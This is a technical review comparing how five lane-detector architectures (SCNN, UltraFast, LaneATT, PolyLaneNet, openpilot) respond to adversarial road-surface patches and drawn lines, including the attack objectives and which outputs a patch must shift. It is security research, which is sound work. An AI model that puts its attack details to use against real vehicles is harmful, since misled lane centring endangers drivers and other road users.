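# Comparative vulnerability of lane detector architectures to road-surface adversarial patches

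## Lane centring, road patches and what counts as a successful attack

Lane centring is a driver-assistance function that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo all offer it on some of their cars. The engineering body SAE International classes it as Level 2 automation, which means the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. These systems mostly find the lane with a front camera, and the best run a neural network on the camera's images.

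A patterned patch or a single false line on the road can mislead such a network. The networks describe lanes in quite different ways. Some label every pixel as lane line or background. Others pick one position per image row, adjust a preset straight line, output the coefficients of a curve, or predict the path the car should drive. Researchers disagree about whether any of these designs is harder to mislead than the rest, partly because they define a successful attack differently.

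### From the camera to the steering wheel

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides a typical lane-centring system into three steps: lane detection, lateral control and vehicle actuation. In the first step, the software crops the camera image to the stretch of road ahead, and a network locates the left and right lines of the ego lane (the lane the car is driving in). Many systems then fit a smooth curve through the points the network returns. In the second step, the software computes a desired path, usually midway between the two lines, and a controller works out the steering angle needed to follow it, given the car's speed and current steering. The third step turns that angle into a series of small steering commands.

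*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) reports that openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can fit to many ordinary cars, runs detection and lateral control 20 times a second. It sends actuation commands 100 times a second, so each steering decision produces five commands, and each command can change the steering angle by at most 0.25°.

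An error in the first step affects the steering because the controller receives only two curves, not an image of the road, and steers midway between them. If both curves bend left, a correctly working controller turns the car left. Other functions may also miss the error. When Sato and colleagues fed a simulated attack into a real car running openpilot, the lane departure warning did not trigger because it relies on the same detected lines.

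Some detection errors do little harm. As Sato and Chen point out, a car can stay centred even when the detected lines are some distance from the real ones, provided the two are parallel. Errors close to the car matter more than errors in the distance. Failing to detect the far line of a neighbouring lane does no harm unless the software takes some other line for the edge of the ego lane. An attacker therefore has to change the shape or identity of the two detected lines that the controller uses.

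### Adversarial examples, on a screen and on a road

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, by calculation, so that a neural network gets it wrong. Attackers usually calculate the changes by adapting the method used to train networks. During training, software computes how the network's error would change if each of its weights changed slightly (the gradient), then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker does the same calculation for the pixels of an image, but adjusts them to increase the error. Many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output if they all shift it in the same direction.

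An attack differs from ordinary dirt because its pattern is calculated. *Off the Rails* (2026) compared the two on driving planners, networks that output a trajectory for the car. On one recorded drive, a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners, while a patch of random texture left their collision rates unchanged. This is limited evidence because it comes from a single drive and from planners rather than lane detectors, but it fits the general expectation that a network will tolerate most stains and fail on a few specific ones.

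Such attacks can also work in the physical world, using printed patterns. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reviews work in which posters, patches and altered signs caused misclassification or steering errors under varying viewpoints and lighting. Physical attacks are harder than digital ones, where the attacker can choose new pixels for every frame. A printed pattern is fixed, but the car moves about a metre per frame at 45 mph, so each frame shows the pattern larger and from a different angle. Blur and changing light also alter its appearance.

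Lane centring makes an attack harder because fooling the detector for one frame barely moves the car. Even if a patch makes the controller request a 90° turn of the steering, the car can execute only five commands of 0.25°, or 1.25° in all, before the next frame arrives. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph this moves the car sideways by 0.3 millimetres at most. To push a car out of its lane, the patch has to fool the detector over many consecutive frames so that the steering error accumulates.

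### The dirty road patch

Sato and colleagues designed the dirty road patch to address that problem. It is a grey pattern computed to mislead a lane detector while looking like dirt or a repair. The computation is awkward because each frame depends on the ones before it. If the patch pulls the car to the left in one frame, the camera sees the road from further left in the next. A pattern optimised on a recording of normal driving would therefore be fitted to views that the car no longer has once it is under attack.

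Their method therefore simulates the drive as part of the optimisation. It starts from a recording of the road without an attack and digitally inserts a candidate pattern. The lane-centring software computes a steering angle from the first frame, and a simple model of the car's motion converts that angle into a new position. The method then shifts and rotates the next recorded frame to show the road from that position. Repeating this through the clip produces the sequence of views that this pattern would cause.

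The method then uses those views to improve the pattern and runs the drive again. It cannot maximise the steering angle directly because the controller's calculations do not yield usable gradients, so it targets the desired path, which is computed one step earlier. The sideways position of that path at a distance d ahead of the car in frame t is ρ<sub>t</sub>(d). The method maximises the slope of ρ<sub>t</sub> towards the chosen side, summed over all distances and frames, minus a penalty for how strongly the pattern alters the road surface. Sato and colleagues call this "lane bending". Each update averages the gradients from all the frames, so the finished pattern is a compromise between near and far views.

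Several limits keep the patch looking like part of the road:

- The pattern may only lighten an asphalt-coloured base, in shades of grey.
- It must stay darker than the real lane lines.
- Only a set share of its area may change, half in most of the experiments.
- Where the patch covers a lane line, the same line reappears on top of it.

The last limit matters most for interpreting the results. It means a human looking at the road still sees the original lane, complete and in the right place, and the attack would be easier without it. In a survey of 100 drivers judging still images of one local road, fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the patch took effect, even with the most conspicuous version.

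A drawn-line attack is cruder. It adds one false line to the road, using a search to choose the line's position, angle and width. The line is undisguised, so a driver can see it as well as the camera can. Earlier researchers had misled a Tesla with white stickers on a road that had no lane lines, and others had done so by projecting lines from a drone at night. On roads that already had lines, a drawn line worked much less well against openpilot than the dirty road patch did. But the patch exploits quirks in how a network responds to texture, while a drawn line closely resembles the real lines the network is trained to detect, so there is no obvious reason why a detector that resists one should resist the other.

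*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists other attacks on lane detection, which use shadows, tyre marks, digital billboards or backdoors planted in the training data. The controlled comparison of detector designs used only patches and drawn lines.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network's weights and can compute exact gradients. Sato and colleagues assume this access, arguing that an attacker could buy the same model of car and reverse-engineer it, and that openpilot's code is already public.

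A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs. The attacker can still estimate a gradient by comparing the outputs for many slightly different patterns, but the estimate is noisy for a patch with thousands of adjustable pixels. A drawn line has only a few adjustable numbers, which an ordinary search can optimize well enough. The same level of access can therefore produce a weak patch but a strong line. If a detector withstands a black-box patch, it may be mainly because the search was weak, not because the detector is robust.

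A middle course is to compute the attack on one network and use it on another. Researchers call the effect on the second network transfer. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that physical patches are usually built for a single model and transfer poorly to others. They studied object detectors, and lane detectors may not behave the same way.

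### The 0.735-metre test

Fooling one component of a driving system does not always misdirect the car, so an attack's success cannot be judged solely by how far it displaces the detected lines in the image. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still have no effect on a complete driving system, once tracking, planning and control were included. The alternative is a closed-loop test, in which the detector's output steers a simulated car and the car's new position determines the next image.

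For highway driving, Sato and colleagues count an attack as successful if the car deviates sideways by more than 0.735 m from its unattacked course within 2.5 seconds. Sato and Chen (2021) used the same criterion to compare detectors in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*.

The distance comes from geometry. A car of width C in the middle of a lane of width L has (L − C)/2 of free space on each side. The lane is 3.6 m wide, the standard figure for US freeways in the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) guidance page *Lane Width*. The car is a Toyota RAV4, the model used to record the test drives, and the result of 0.735 m implies a width of 2.13 m. That width includes the mirrors, so when the attack first counts as successful, a mirror is level with the lane line and the tyres are still inside it. For local roads the same formula gives 0.285 m, which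 corresponds to a lane of 2.7 m, the narrowest that FHWA lists for such roads.

The 2.5 seconds are meant to represent a driver's average reaction time. Sato and colleagues took the figure from California's commercial driver handbook, which allows 1¾ seconds for an alert driver to recognise a hazard and another ¾ to 1 second to hit the brakes, or 2.5 to 2.75 seconds in total. The figure describes braking, but Sato and colleagues apply it to steering, arguing that a driver whose car is steering itself is as passive at the wheel as a normal driver is at the brake.

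AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (1994), the American manual for road designers, treats 2.5 seconds as a deliberately cautious reaction time rather than an average, adequate for about 90% of drivers in the study behind it. If so, a typical driver brakes sooner, and the criterion is somewhat generous to the attacker. Evidence from assisted driving is mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars on a track and concluded that a driver needs at least 1.87 seconds to take back the steering. But their two drivers were experienced and knew what was coming, and the time was measured from a warning by the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, likewise counts takeover time from the car's request to take over. A patch may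 not trigger a request, in which case the driver has to notice the drift unaided. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an earlier experiment in which drivers steered less steadily after taking over from automatic steering. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working.

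It seems best to treat the 2.5-second limit as a convention. A comparison of detectors applies the same limit to every design, so its exact length matters less than it would in an estimate of real danger. It could still affect the ranking if attacks take longer to succeed against some designs than others.

### Targeted, untargeted and benign failures

Each attack in these tests is meant to steer the car to a particular side. The targeted success rate is the share of scenarios in which the car deviates by more than 0.735 m to the intended side. The untargeted rate includes deviations of that size to either side. If a patch meant to pull the car left sends it 0.9 m to the right, the attack counts as a success only in the untargeted rate. The untargeted rate is therefore always at least as high as the targeted rate, and a wide gap between them suggests that the attack disrupts the steering but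 gives the attacker little control over its direction.

The benign failure rate is the share of scenarios in which the simulated car strays more than 0.735 m from the human driver's course with no attack present. It should be zero, but Sato and Chen explain that the motion model is imperfect and that human drivers do not always keep to the middle of the lane. They therefore measure attacks against the simulated car's own unattacked course, which removes some, but probably not all, of this error from the attack figures. A detector that already lets the car wander on a clean road may also be easier to attack, in which case its attack success rate partly reflects how poorly it suits the simulation.

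A success rate also doesn't show how far the car drifted. For their 2022 study, Sato and Chen introduced end-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD), measured in metres. It is the maximum of |L<sub>t</sub> − C<sub>t</sub>| over the test period, where L<sub>t</sub> is the car's sideways position at time t and C<sub>t</sub> is the centre of the lane. Lower is better. The test period was one second and deviation is measured from the lane centre, so these figures do not translate directly into success rates. A car half a metre off centre after one second would count as safe under a 0.735 m threshold, but it might well cross that threshold before 2.5 seconds.

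With these measures, an experiment can test whether the way a network represents a lane affects where the car ends up under attack. In such an experiment, detectors of different designs face the same kind of attack on the same roads, and the same controller turns their output into steering. Sato and Chen tested this with four designs in 2021 and again in 2022, using detectors of that period.

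## How five kinds of lane detector work and where a patch can act

All five designs first pass the camera image through a backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. The backbone slides small filters across the image in many layers and produces a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers about the part of the image around it. Those numbers might indicate that a bright slanting edge runs through that spot. The area of the image that can affect a cell is called its receptive field.

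The designs differ in the second, usually smaller part of the network, which turns the feature map into lane lines. This part largely determines which areas of the image can influence a given line. It also determines how many outputs must change to bend the line near the car, where errors affect steering most.

Sato and Chen sort lane detectors into four types and choose one detector from each: SCNN, UltraFast, LaneATT and PolyLaneNet. openpilot's model does not fit neatly into any of the four, so it counts as a fifth type.

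### SCNN: a probability for every pixel

A segmentation detector labels each pixel as lane line or background. Sato and Chen chose SCNN, a detector of this kind, because it won the 2017 TuSimple challenge, a lane detection competition on images of American highways. They also cite a reverse-engineering study that found a segmentation detector in the Tesla Model S.

SCNN outputs a map for each of four lane lines (Pan, Shi and colleagues, *Spatial As Deep*, 2017). Each map gives the probability that each pixel belongs to that line. A small network then uses the maps to estimate whether each line is present. The training labels marked each line as a stripe 16 pixels wide in an image 800 pixels wide and 288 high.

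Lane lines are awkward for ordinary filters because they are long and thin and often run behind other cars. The evidence for a hidden stretch of line lies elsewhere in the picture. Pan and colleagues therefore added a step that carries information across the feature map. It cuts the map into horizontal slices, one per row, and starts with the top slice. A small filter processes that slice, and the step adds the result to the slice below. The updated second slice then goes through the same filter and changes the third, and so on to the bottom. In symbols, with X<sub>j</sub> for slice j before the step and X′<sub>j</sub> for the same slice after it:

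X′<sub>j</sub> = X<sub>j</sub> + f(K ∗ X′<sub>j−1</sub>)

K is the filter, and f sets negative values to zero. The network repeats the procedure from bottom to top, then with vertical slices from left to right and from right to left.

The prime on the right-hand side means that each slice passes on what it has already received, so a message can cross the whole map. When Pan and colleagues removed the prime, each slice passed on only its original content, and the F1 score (which penalises both missed and falsely detected lines) fell from 71.6 to 65.2. They take this as a sign that pixels use information from far away.

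The last step turns the maps into lines. For each line whose existence score is above 0.5, the software picks the pixel with the highest probability in every twentieth row of the map. It then joins these points with cubic splines, which are smooth curves that pass through every point.

SCNN therefore reduces each line from 230,400 probabilities to about 14 points. A patch only has to change which pixel scores highest in the rows that the software reads. In each row, the point stays in place until a false position becomes more probable than the true one, then jumps all the way to the false position. To bend the line near the car, the patch has to achieve this in several neighbouring rows and at consistent positions, because a single wrong row only puts a kink in the spline.

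The patch could in principle do this from a distance, since SCNN's message passing connects every pixel with every other. It is less clear how much SCNN relies on these connections. Sato and Chen suggest that it depends less on global information than the three detectors they compared it with.

### UltraFast: one position in each row

SCNN processed only 7.5 images a second on the hardware that Qin, Wang and Li used, while openpilot needs 20. Their own detector, presented in *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (2020), processes more than 300. It avoids most of the computation by not labelling pixels.

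UltraFast is a row-anchor detector: it picks one horizontal position per lane line in each of a fixed set of image rows. TuSimple images are 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. UltraFast uses 56 of their rows, from row 160 to row 710 in steps of 10, and divides each into 100 cells. A cell is thus 12.8 pixels wide. For every line and every row, the network scores the 100 cells and a further option that stands for "no line in this row":

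P<sub>i,j</sub> = f<sup>ij</sup>(X)

Here P<sub>i,j</sub> is the list of 101 scores for line i in row j, f<sup>ij</sup> is the classifier for that line and row, and X is the features of the whole image.

The software does not simply take the best cell. It converts the 100 cell scores into probabilities that add up to one, and computes the average position:

Loc<sub>i,j</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> k · Prob<sub>i,j,k</sub>

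UltraFast's average can fall between two cells, which made the detector slightly more accurate on TuSimple than taking the most probable cell (95.87% against 95.77%). But the average also shifts when a patch moves only part of the probability. If all the probability is on cell 30 and a patch moves a fifth of it to cell 50, the most probable cell is still 30, but the average moves to 34, about 51 pixels to the right. A weak disturbance that doesn't affect SCNN's peak search therefore causes a small error in UltraFast.

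X covers the whole image because, Qin and colleagues argue, when a car hides a lane line, the other lines, the shape of the road and even the direction of the cars indicate where the hidden line must be. This also means that a patch anywhere in view can affect the choice in any row. But each choice also draws on all the road that the attacker has not touched, which may keep the choice from changing. The design alone does not show which effect is stronger.

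Two penalties during training encourage sensible shapes. One grows when the probabilities in neighbouring rows differ. The other grows when the line changes slope:

|(Loc<sub>i,j</sub> − Loc<sub>i,j+1</sub>) − (Loc<sub>i,j+1</sub> − Loc<sub>i,j+2</sub>)|

This expression is zero for a straight line. But the penalties affect only the weights learned in training. The output format still allows the positions predicted at rows 500 and 510 to be inconsistent, so an attacked line can still kink.

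The detector computes 5,656 scores for each line and reduces them to at most 56 positions. To bend a line near the car, a patch has to shift the probabilities in the lower rows, mostly to the same side.

### LaneATT: preset lines and corrections

LaneATT is a line-anchor detector, a type that scores preset lines and shifts the best ones to fit the lane. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020) defines 2,782 straight lines for it, each starting at the left, right or bottom edge of the image and running at a fixed angle. Many of these never come near a real lane line, so the standard version keeps the 1,000 that matched most often in the training images.

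For each image the detector goes through four steps:

1. It collects features along every preset line, taking one cell from each row of the feature map that the line crosses. The result is a list of features a<sub>i</sub> for line i.
2. A layer called attention reads a<sub>i</sub> and assigns a weight w<sub>ij</sub> to every other preset line j. The weighted sum Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>a<sub>j</sub> forms a second list, which brings in evidence from the rest of the road.
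3. From both lists the network computes two scores (lane line or background), a length, and 72 offsets. Each offset is the horizontal distance between the preset line and the predicted lane line at one height.
4. Several preset lines usually end up on the same lane line. The software measures the average horizontal distance between candidates over the rows they share, and where two lie too close together it deletes the one with the lower score.

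Each candidate consists of 75 numbers. An attacker can bend the line by changing a candidate's offsets, which resembles an attack on UltraFast because many numbers have to change in a coordinated way. An attacker can instead raise the score of a different candidate that runs off at an angle. If this false candidate lies close to the true one and scores higher, the fourth step deletes the true one. If it lies further away, both remain, and the software after the detector has to select which marks the edge of the ego lane.

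This second possibility suggests that a drawn line could be especially effective against LaneATT, because a straight white line on the road produces much the same features along a preset line as a real marking does. Sato and Chen raise the same idea. It is plausible given the design, but the network could have learned to tell drawn lines from real markings.

In tests by Tabelini and colleagues, removing the attention step lowered the F1 score on CULane, a large set of road images from Beijing, from 76.68 to 75.78. Taking features from one point per preset line, instead of along its whole length, lowered it to 64.89. These results suggest that on ordinary images most of the useful information lies along the line, so the best place for a patch is probably on or beside it. A patch elsewhere can still affect the detector's output through attention, and each cell's receptive field extends beyond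 the cell.

### PolyLaneNet: four coefficients

PolyLaneNet comes from the same group. It is a curve regressor, a network that outputs the coefficients of a curve for each lane line. Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020), in *PolyLaneNet*, describe a line by giving its horizontal position x as a function of the height y in the image:

x = a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>y + a<sub>2</sub>y² + a<sub>3</sub>y³

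A single fully connected layer follows the backbone, so every output depends on every feature the layer receives. For each line, the layer outputs the four coefficients, a vertical offset that helps determine the line's extent, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It also outputs the height of the horizon, which is shared by all the lines and above which no line continues. The software drops lines with a confidence below 0.5 and doesn't need to search for peaks or remove duplicates.

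Six numbers describe a line, and only four of them, the coefficients, give its shape. All six depend on the whole image, so a patch has no particular row or candidate to target. To bend the line near the car, the patch has to alter the features enough to change the coefficients.

How easily a patch can change PolyLaneNet's output may depend on the training data. Most lane lines in the TuSimple images are close to straight. A version of PolyLaneNet that could draw only straight lines reached 88.63% accuracy on the validation images, and the standard cubic version reached 88.62%. Tabelini and colleagues conclude that the network is biased towards straight lines and performs poorly on sharp curves. An attacker may therefore find it hard to make the network predict a curved line. On a straight motorway, the bias also favours the correct prediction. But it does not prevent the network from predicting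 a straight line that points in the wrong direction, which can also steer a car out of its lane.

### openpilot: points on the road and a memory

The fifth type is the path predictor, a network that outputs the path the car should drive and sometimes the lane lines too. openpilot version 0.7.0, from December 2019, outputs both. Sato and colleagues describe its model in some detail because it was the main target of their dirty road patch.

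The model outputs three curves as seen from above: the left line, the right line and a driving path. Each curve has 385 numbers: 192 points at one-metre intervals ahead of the car, an uncertainty for each point and one confidence score for the whole curve. Ordinary software then fits a cubic to each set of points. It takes the midpoint between the two lines and averages it with the driving path, giving more weight to whichever has the higher confidence.

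Sato and Chen group openpilot with PolyLaneNet because both represent the final lane line as a polynomial, but they produce it differently. PolyLaneNet's network outputs the coefficients directly, whereas openpilot's network outputs points and a fixed calculation fits a curve to them. The fit smooths over a few isolated points displaced by a patch, but a long run of displaced points changes the curve.

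Openpilot's extra path can also reduce a patch's effect. Suppose a patch shifts only the left line, by half a metre. In Sato and Chen's tests of the other four detectors, the car follows the midpoint of the two lines, which moves by 25 cm. In openpilot, if the midpoint and the path have equal weight and the path is unchanged, the course moves by only 12.5 cm. This protection depends on the path staying where it was, but all three curves come from one network and one image, so a patch may well move them together.

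openpilot's model also has a memory. Along with each image, which is 512 pixels wide and 256 high, it receives 512 numbers from a middle layer of the network as it stood one frame earlier. Lane lines change little in a twentieth of a second, so the previous frame is a good guide to the next one. When the car first reaches a patch, the memory of clean road may delay the error. After a second of driving over the patch, the memory contains mostly attacked frames and may prolong it.

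The other four detectors process each image without using earlier ones. Sato and Chen attribute this to the benchmarks, because the TuSimple challenge allowed less than 200 milliseconds per frame and CULane does not supply continuous frames.

openpilot has changed its model many times since: *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) counts 6,472 outputs in a later version, and the one in *Lao Siji* (2026) takes in eight pairs of frames at once.

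### The same half-metre in five forms

To compare the detectors, we can imagine a car exactly in the middle of a 3.6 m wide lane on a straight, flat road. The left line is 1.8 m to the left of the camera. An attacker wants the line to appear half a metre further right, at 1.3 m, so that the car steers right.

The position of the line in the image depends on the camera. This example assumes, for round numbers, a camera 1.5 m above the road, pointing straight ahead, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an image of 1280 by 720 pixels and the horizon at row 240. A point on the road Z metres ahead of the camera and X metres to its right then appears in column 640 + 1000X/Z and row 240 + 1500/Z.

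| Distance ahead | Image row | True column | Shifted column | Shift in pixels | Shift in UltraFast cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 540 | 280 | 380 | 100 | 7.8 |
| 10 m | 390 | 460 | 510 | 50 | 3.9 |
| 25 m | 300 | 568 | 588 | 20 | 1.6 |

The same half-metre covers 100 pixels close to the car and 20 pixels further away. The nearest stretch of road fills most of the picture below the horizon. The road within 10 m of the car lies below row 390, and 33 of UltraFast's 56 rows are at or below that row. To shift the line over this stretch, a patch has to move the average position in all 33, by about 4 cells in the top row and 12 in the bottom row.

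SCNN works on a smaller image, in which the shift at 5 m is 62.5 pixels. The lane stripes it learned are 16 pixels wide, so the false stripe is well clear of the true one, and the patch has to produce a separate, stronger peak there in the map. At 25 m the shift is 12.5 pixels, and the two stripes overlap. The software reads six or seven rows between the 10 m mark and the bottom of the image, and the false peak has to be higher than the true one in each of them.

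For LaneATT, the true line meets the bottom edge of the image at column 64, at an angle of about 40°. The shifted line meets it at column 224, at about 49°. An attacker can either raise the score of a preset line near the shifted line or keep the original preset line and change 48 of its 72 offsets. These changes range from almost nothing near the horizon to 80 pixels at the bottom of LaneATT's half-size image.

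PolyLaneNet needs the fewest changes of the four. In full-image pixel coordinates, the true line is x = 928 − 1.2y and the shifted line is x = 848 − 0.867y, so two coefficients change and the other two stay at zero.

Because openpilot's view from above has no perspective, all 192 points of the left line move by half a metre. In the fitted cubic, only the constant term changes, from −1.8 to −1.3.

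The example also shows why other errors are more useful to an attacker than a shift. If the left line always appears 0.5 m too far right, the midpoint is always 0.25 m off. The car moves over by that distance and stays there, well short of the 0.735 m that counts as a successful attack.

Raising one PolyLaneNet coefficient, a<sub>0</sub>, from 928 to 1028 moves the line 100 pixels to the right in every row. On the road, that is a shift of 0.5 m at a distance of 5 m, 1 m at 10 m and 2.5 m at 25 m. The line is still straight, but it veers right by 10 cm for every metre, an angle of nearly 6°. The midpoint of the lane veers by half as much. If the error persists once the car has turned to follow the midpoint, the car drifts 0.735 m within about 15 m, which takes about three-quarters of a second at 45 mph. The "lane bending" objective of Sato and colleagues rewards this kind of error.

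### What the number of outputs can and cannot tell

The five designs differ enormously in how many numbers they use for one line.

| Detector | Network outputs for one line | What remains after extraction |
|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 230,400 pixel probabilities and an existence score | About 14 points, joined by splines |
| UltraFast | 5,656 cell scores | Up to 56 positions |
| LaneATT | 75 numbers for each of 1,000 candidates | Up to 72 positions for each surviving candidate |
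| PolyLaneNet | 6, plus a horizon common to all lines | 4 coefficients |
| openpilot 0.7.0 | 385 | 4 coefficients |

PolyLaneNet may look like the safest detector in this table because it outputs a cubic, which cannot have a kink. A patch therefore cannot make its line jump sideways for two metres and then return. UltraFast and SCNN can output such a line, and so can LaneATT if its offsets are unusual enough.

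The same property is also a weakness, because two different cubics can meet at three heights at most. If a patch changes a PolyLaneNet line at all, it moves the line at practically every height, including where the road is clean and the marking is clearly visible. In a row-anchor detector, by contrast, a wrong choice in row 300 can leave row 600 unchanged.

Random errors do less harm to detectors with many outputs. If dirt shifts the detected points left in some rows and right in others, much of the error cancels out when the software fits or follows a curve through them. An error in a single curve coefficient has no other errors to cancel it. But an optimised patch shifts the points in all rows the same way, so the cancelling helps far less against an attack than against ordinary stains.

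The count also leaves out how strongly each number changes with the image. A coefficient that depends on the whole picture might barely move when a patch changes part of the road, or it might be very sensitive to a few features that the patch produces. The output format determines which wrong lines are possible, but the size of the disturbance needed to produce one depends on the weights, which also depend on the backbone and the training data.

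Several predictions follow from the designs, and all of them are hypotheses until someone tests them:

- PolyLaneNet should resist attempts to curve a line, because of its bias towards straight ones. If an attack does succeed, the whole line should tilt.
- SCNN under attack should produce ragged lines, with some points far out of place and others still correct.
- A drawn line should work particularly well against LaneATT.
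- Detectors that use the whole image should react to a patch that lies some distance from the line. They might also resist it better, if the clean part of the image counts for more.

Whether a patch can bend a detected line from a distance is hard to test with the patches in use. In Sato and Chen's 2021 driving simulations, the patch was 5.4 m wide and 36 m long, so it covered the entire lane and both of its lines, with the markings redrawn on top. Even a detector that used only the area right around a line would have picked up the pattern. Only the closest stretch of road was clean in the first frame, because the patch started 7 m ahead of the car. To bend the line there, the influence of the patch had to travel down the image, for instance through SCNN's message passing or the features that LaneATT collects along the whole line. At 45 mph the car covers those 7 m in about a third of a second,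 or seven frames. After that the patch lies directly in front of the car, and the distinction between local and global features probably matters much less.

### Where newer detectors fit

Most later detectors develop one of these designs further. Like LaneATT, CLRNet (2022) scores preset lines and corrects them with offsets, but it does so in several rounds, moving from coarse feature maps to finer ones. CLRerNet keeps that structure and mainly changes how the network learns its confidence scores. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) is an example of continuing work on this type. As long as a detector chooses among candidates by score, an attacker can in principle still try to make it choose the wrong one.

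UFLDv2 is the direct successor of UltraFast. *Ultra Fast Deep Lane Detection with Hybrid Anchor Driven Ordinal Classification* (Qin, Zhang and Li, 2022) adds preset columns to the preset rows. The columns suit lines that run at a shallow angle across the image, because these lines cross few rows but many columns. UFLDv2 also treats the cells as an ordered series, so during training a choice one cell away from the truth counts as a smaller error than one twenty cells away. Like UltraFast, it uses features from the whole image.

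RESA extends SCNN by passing information between distant slices of the feature map as well as neighbouring ones. Some detectors combine types. *Structure Guided Lane Detection* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the vanishing point, where parallel lines seem to meet, to place its preset lines, and adds pixel-by-pixel segmentation to recover the details. A patch might mislead either part of such a detector, though the other part may correct the error.

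BézierLaneNet is a curve regressor that predicts four control points (eight numbers) per line instead of polynomial coefficients. Moving one control point still changes nearly the whole curve, but the effect is strongest near that point, so an error might stay somewhat more local than in PolyLaneNet.

A transformer is a network that uses attention to relate distant parts of its input. Transformers are not a separate type in this scheme because they can output lines in any of the formats above. LSTR, an early example, outputs the parameters of a curve, so it counts as a curve regressor. *CurveFormer++* (2024) also works with curves, but in three dimensions and with information from earlier frames, so it partly resembles openpilot. Two transformer models can therefore differ more in their output than LaneATT and CLRNet do.

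Sato and Chen tested none of these newer detectors. Their result for LaneATT is a reason to try the same attacks on CLRNet, but it does not show how CLRNet would respond, because CLRNet's repeated corrections could either remove an error or reinforce it.

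## How one attack was fitted to four kinds of detector

Comparing output formats requires an attack that works on all of them, and none of the existing attacks did. The dirty road patch maximised the slope of a path seen from above, which suits openpilot, but SCNN, UltraFast, LaneATT and PolyLaneNet all place their lane lines in the driver's view. The researchers who misled a Tesla with stickers had looked for small markings that produced a large false line in the network's pixel map, and only a segmentation detector has such a map. Sato and Chen point out in *WIP*, a 2022 workshop version of their 2021 study, that researchers had tested each attack on only one type of detector.

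Sato and Chen kept the patch and drawn-line attacks but gave both the same new objective. They also added a black-box version of the patch attack, for a total of three attacks.

### The expected road center

The goal of the attack is to change a single number, the "expected road center", which is the average horizontal position of all the lane lines in the image, weighted by their probabilities. Lane lines usually lie on both sides of the car, so their average should fall near the middle of the road. If the middle of the road is also the middle of the image, the expected road center is 0.5, measured in image widths.

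The attack maximises this score to push the car right and minimises it to push the car left. When the lines appear further right, the midpoint between them also shifts right, and the controller steers towards it. Because the attack has to work over many frames, it uses the average score across them.

The calculation depends on the output format. SCNN and UltraFast both produce a grid of probabilities for each lane line, so they share a formula:

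1/(L·H) · Σ<sub>l</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> i · P<sup>l</sup><sub>ij</sub>

L is the number of grids and H the number of rows in each. The sums run over every grid l, column i and row j. P<sup>l</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the probability that lane line l passes through column i in row j.

PolyLaneNet outputs coefficients, so its formula first turns them into positions:

1/(L·|J|) · Σ<sub>l</sub> Σ<sub>j∈J</sub> [j<sup>d</sup>, j<sup>d−1</sup>, …, j, 1] p<sub>l</sub>

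Here L is the number of lines detected, J is a set of sampled heights in the image, and |J| is the number of heights in that set. The polynomial has degree d = 3, and p<sub>l</sub> is the list of its four coefficients for line l. Multiplying each coefficient by its corresponding power of j and adding the results gives the line's horizontal position at height j.

For LaneATT the formula is:

Σ<sub>l∈A</sub> [ 1/|Δ<sup>l</sup>| · Σ<sub>j∈Δ<sup>l</sup></sub> (a<sup>l</sup><sub>j</sub> + δ<sup>l</sup><sub>j</sub>) ] · π<sup>l</sup>

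A is the set of preset lines, and Δ<sup>l</sup> is the set of heights at which preset line l has a position. At height j that position is a<sup>l</sup><sub>j</sub>, and the network's correction to it is δ<sup>l</sup><sub>j</sub>. The part in square brackets is therefore the average position of the corrected line. π<sup>l</sup> is the probability that the corrected line is a lane line.

### Whether the goal is the same for every format

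All three formulas respond when a lane line moves sideways, but they respond differently when a line disappears. For example, an image 10 columns wide might have one vertical lane line in column 3 and another in column 7. If the network detects both lines with full confidence, their average position is 5. A patch might then make the network miss the right line without changing where it detects the left one.

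SCNN's formula still divides by two grids, although one is now empty, so the score falls from 5 to 3/2 (1.5). Moving both lines two columns to the left, which would actually steer the car, lowers the score only to 3. An attack that aims left therefore gains more by erasing one line than by moving both.

The attack cannot lower UltraFast's score by erasing lines if the probabilities in each row add up to one, because any probability that leaves column 7 has to go to another column. The score can then reach 1.5 only if both lines move almost to the left edge. But UltraFast also has an option for "no line in this row", and if the attack's probabilities include that option, erasing lines can lower the score.

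PolyLaneNet's formula divides by the number of lines detected, so the score becomes 3, the position of the remaining line. LaneATT's formula does not divide by the number of lines or by their total probability, so with one candidate on each line, the score starts at 10 and falls to 3.

| Formula | Both lines found | Right line missing | Left line missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
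| UltraFast, rows adding up to one | 5 | Not possible | Not possible |
| PolyLaneNet | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| LaneATT | 10 | 3 | 7 |

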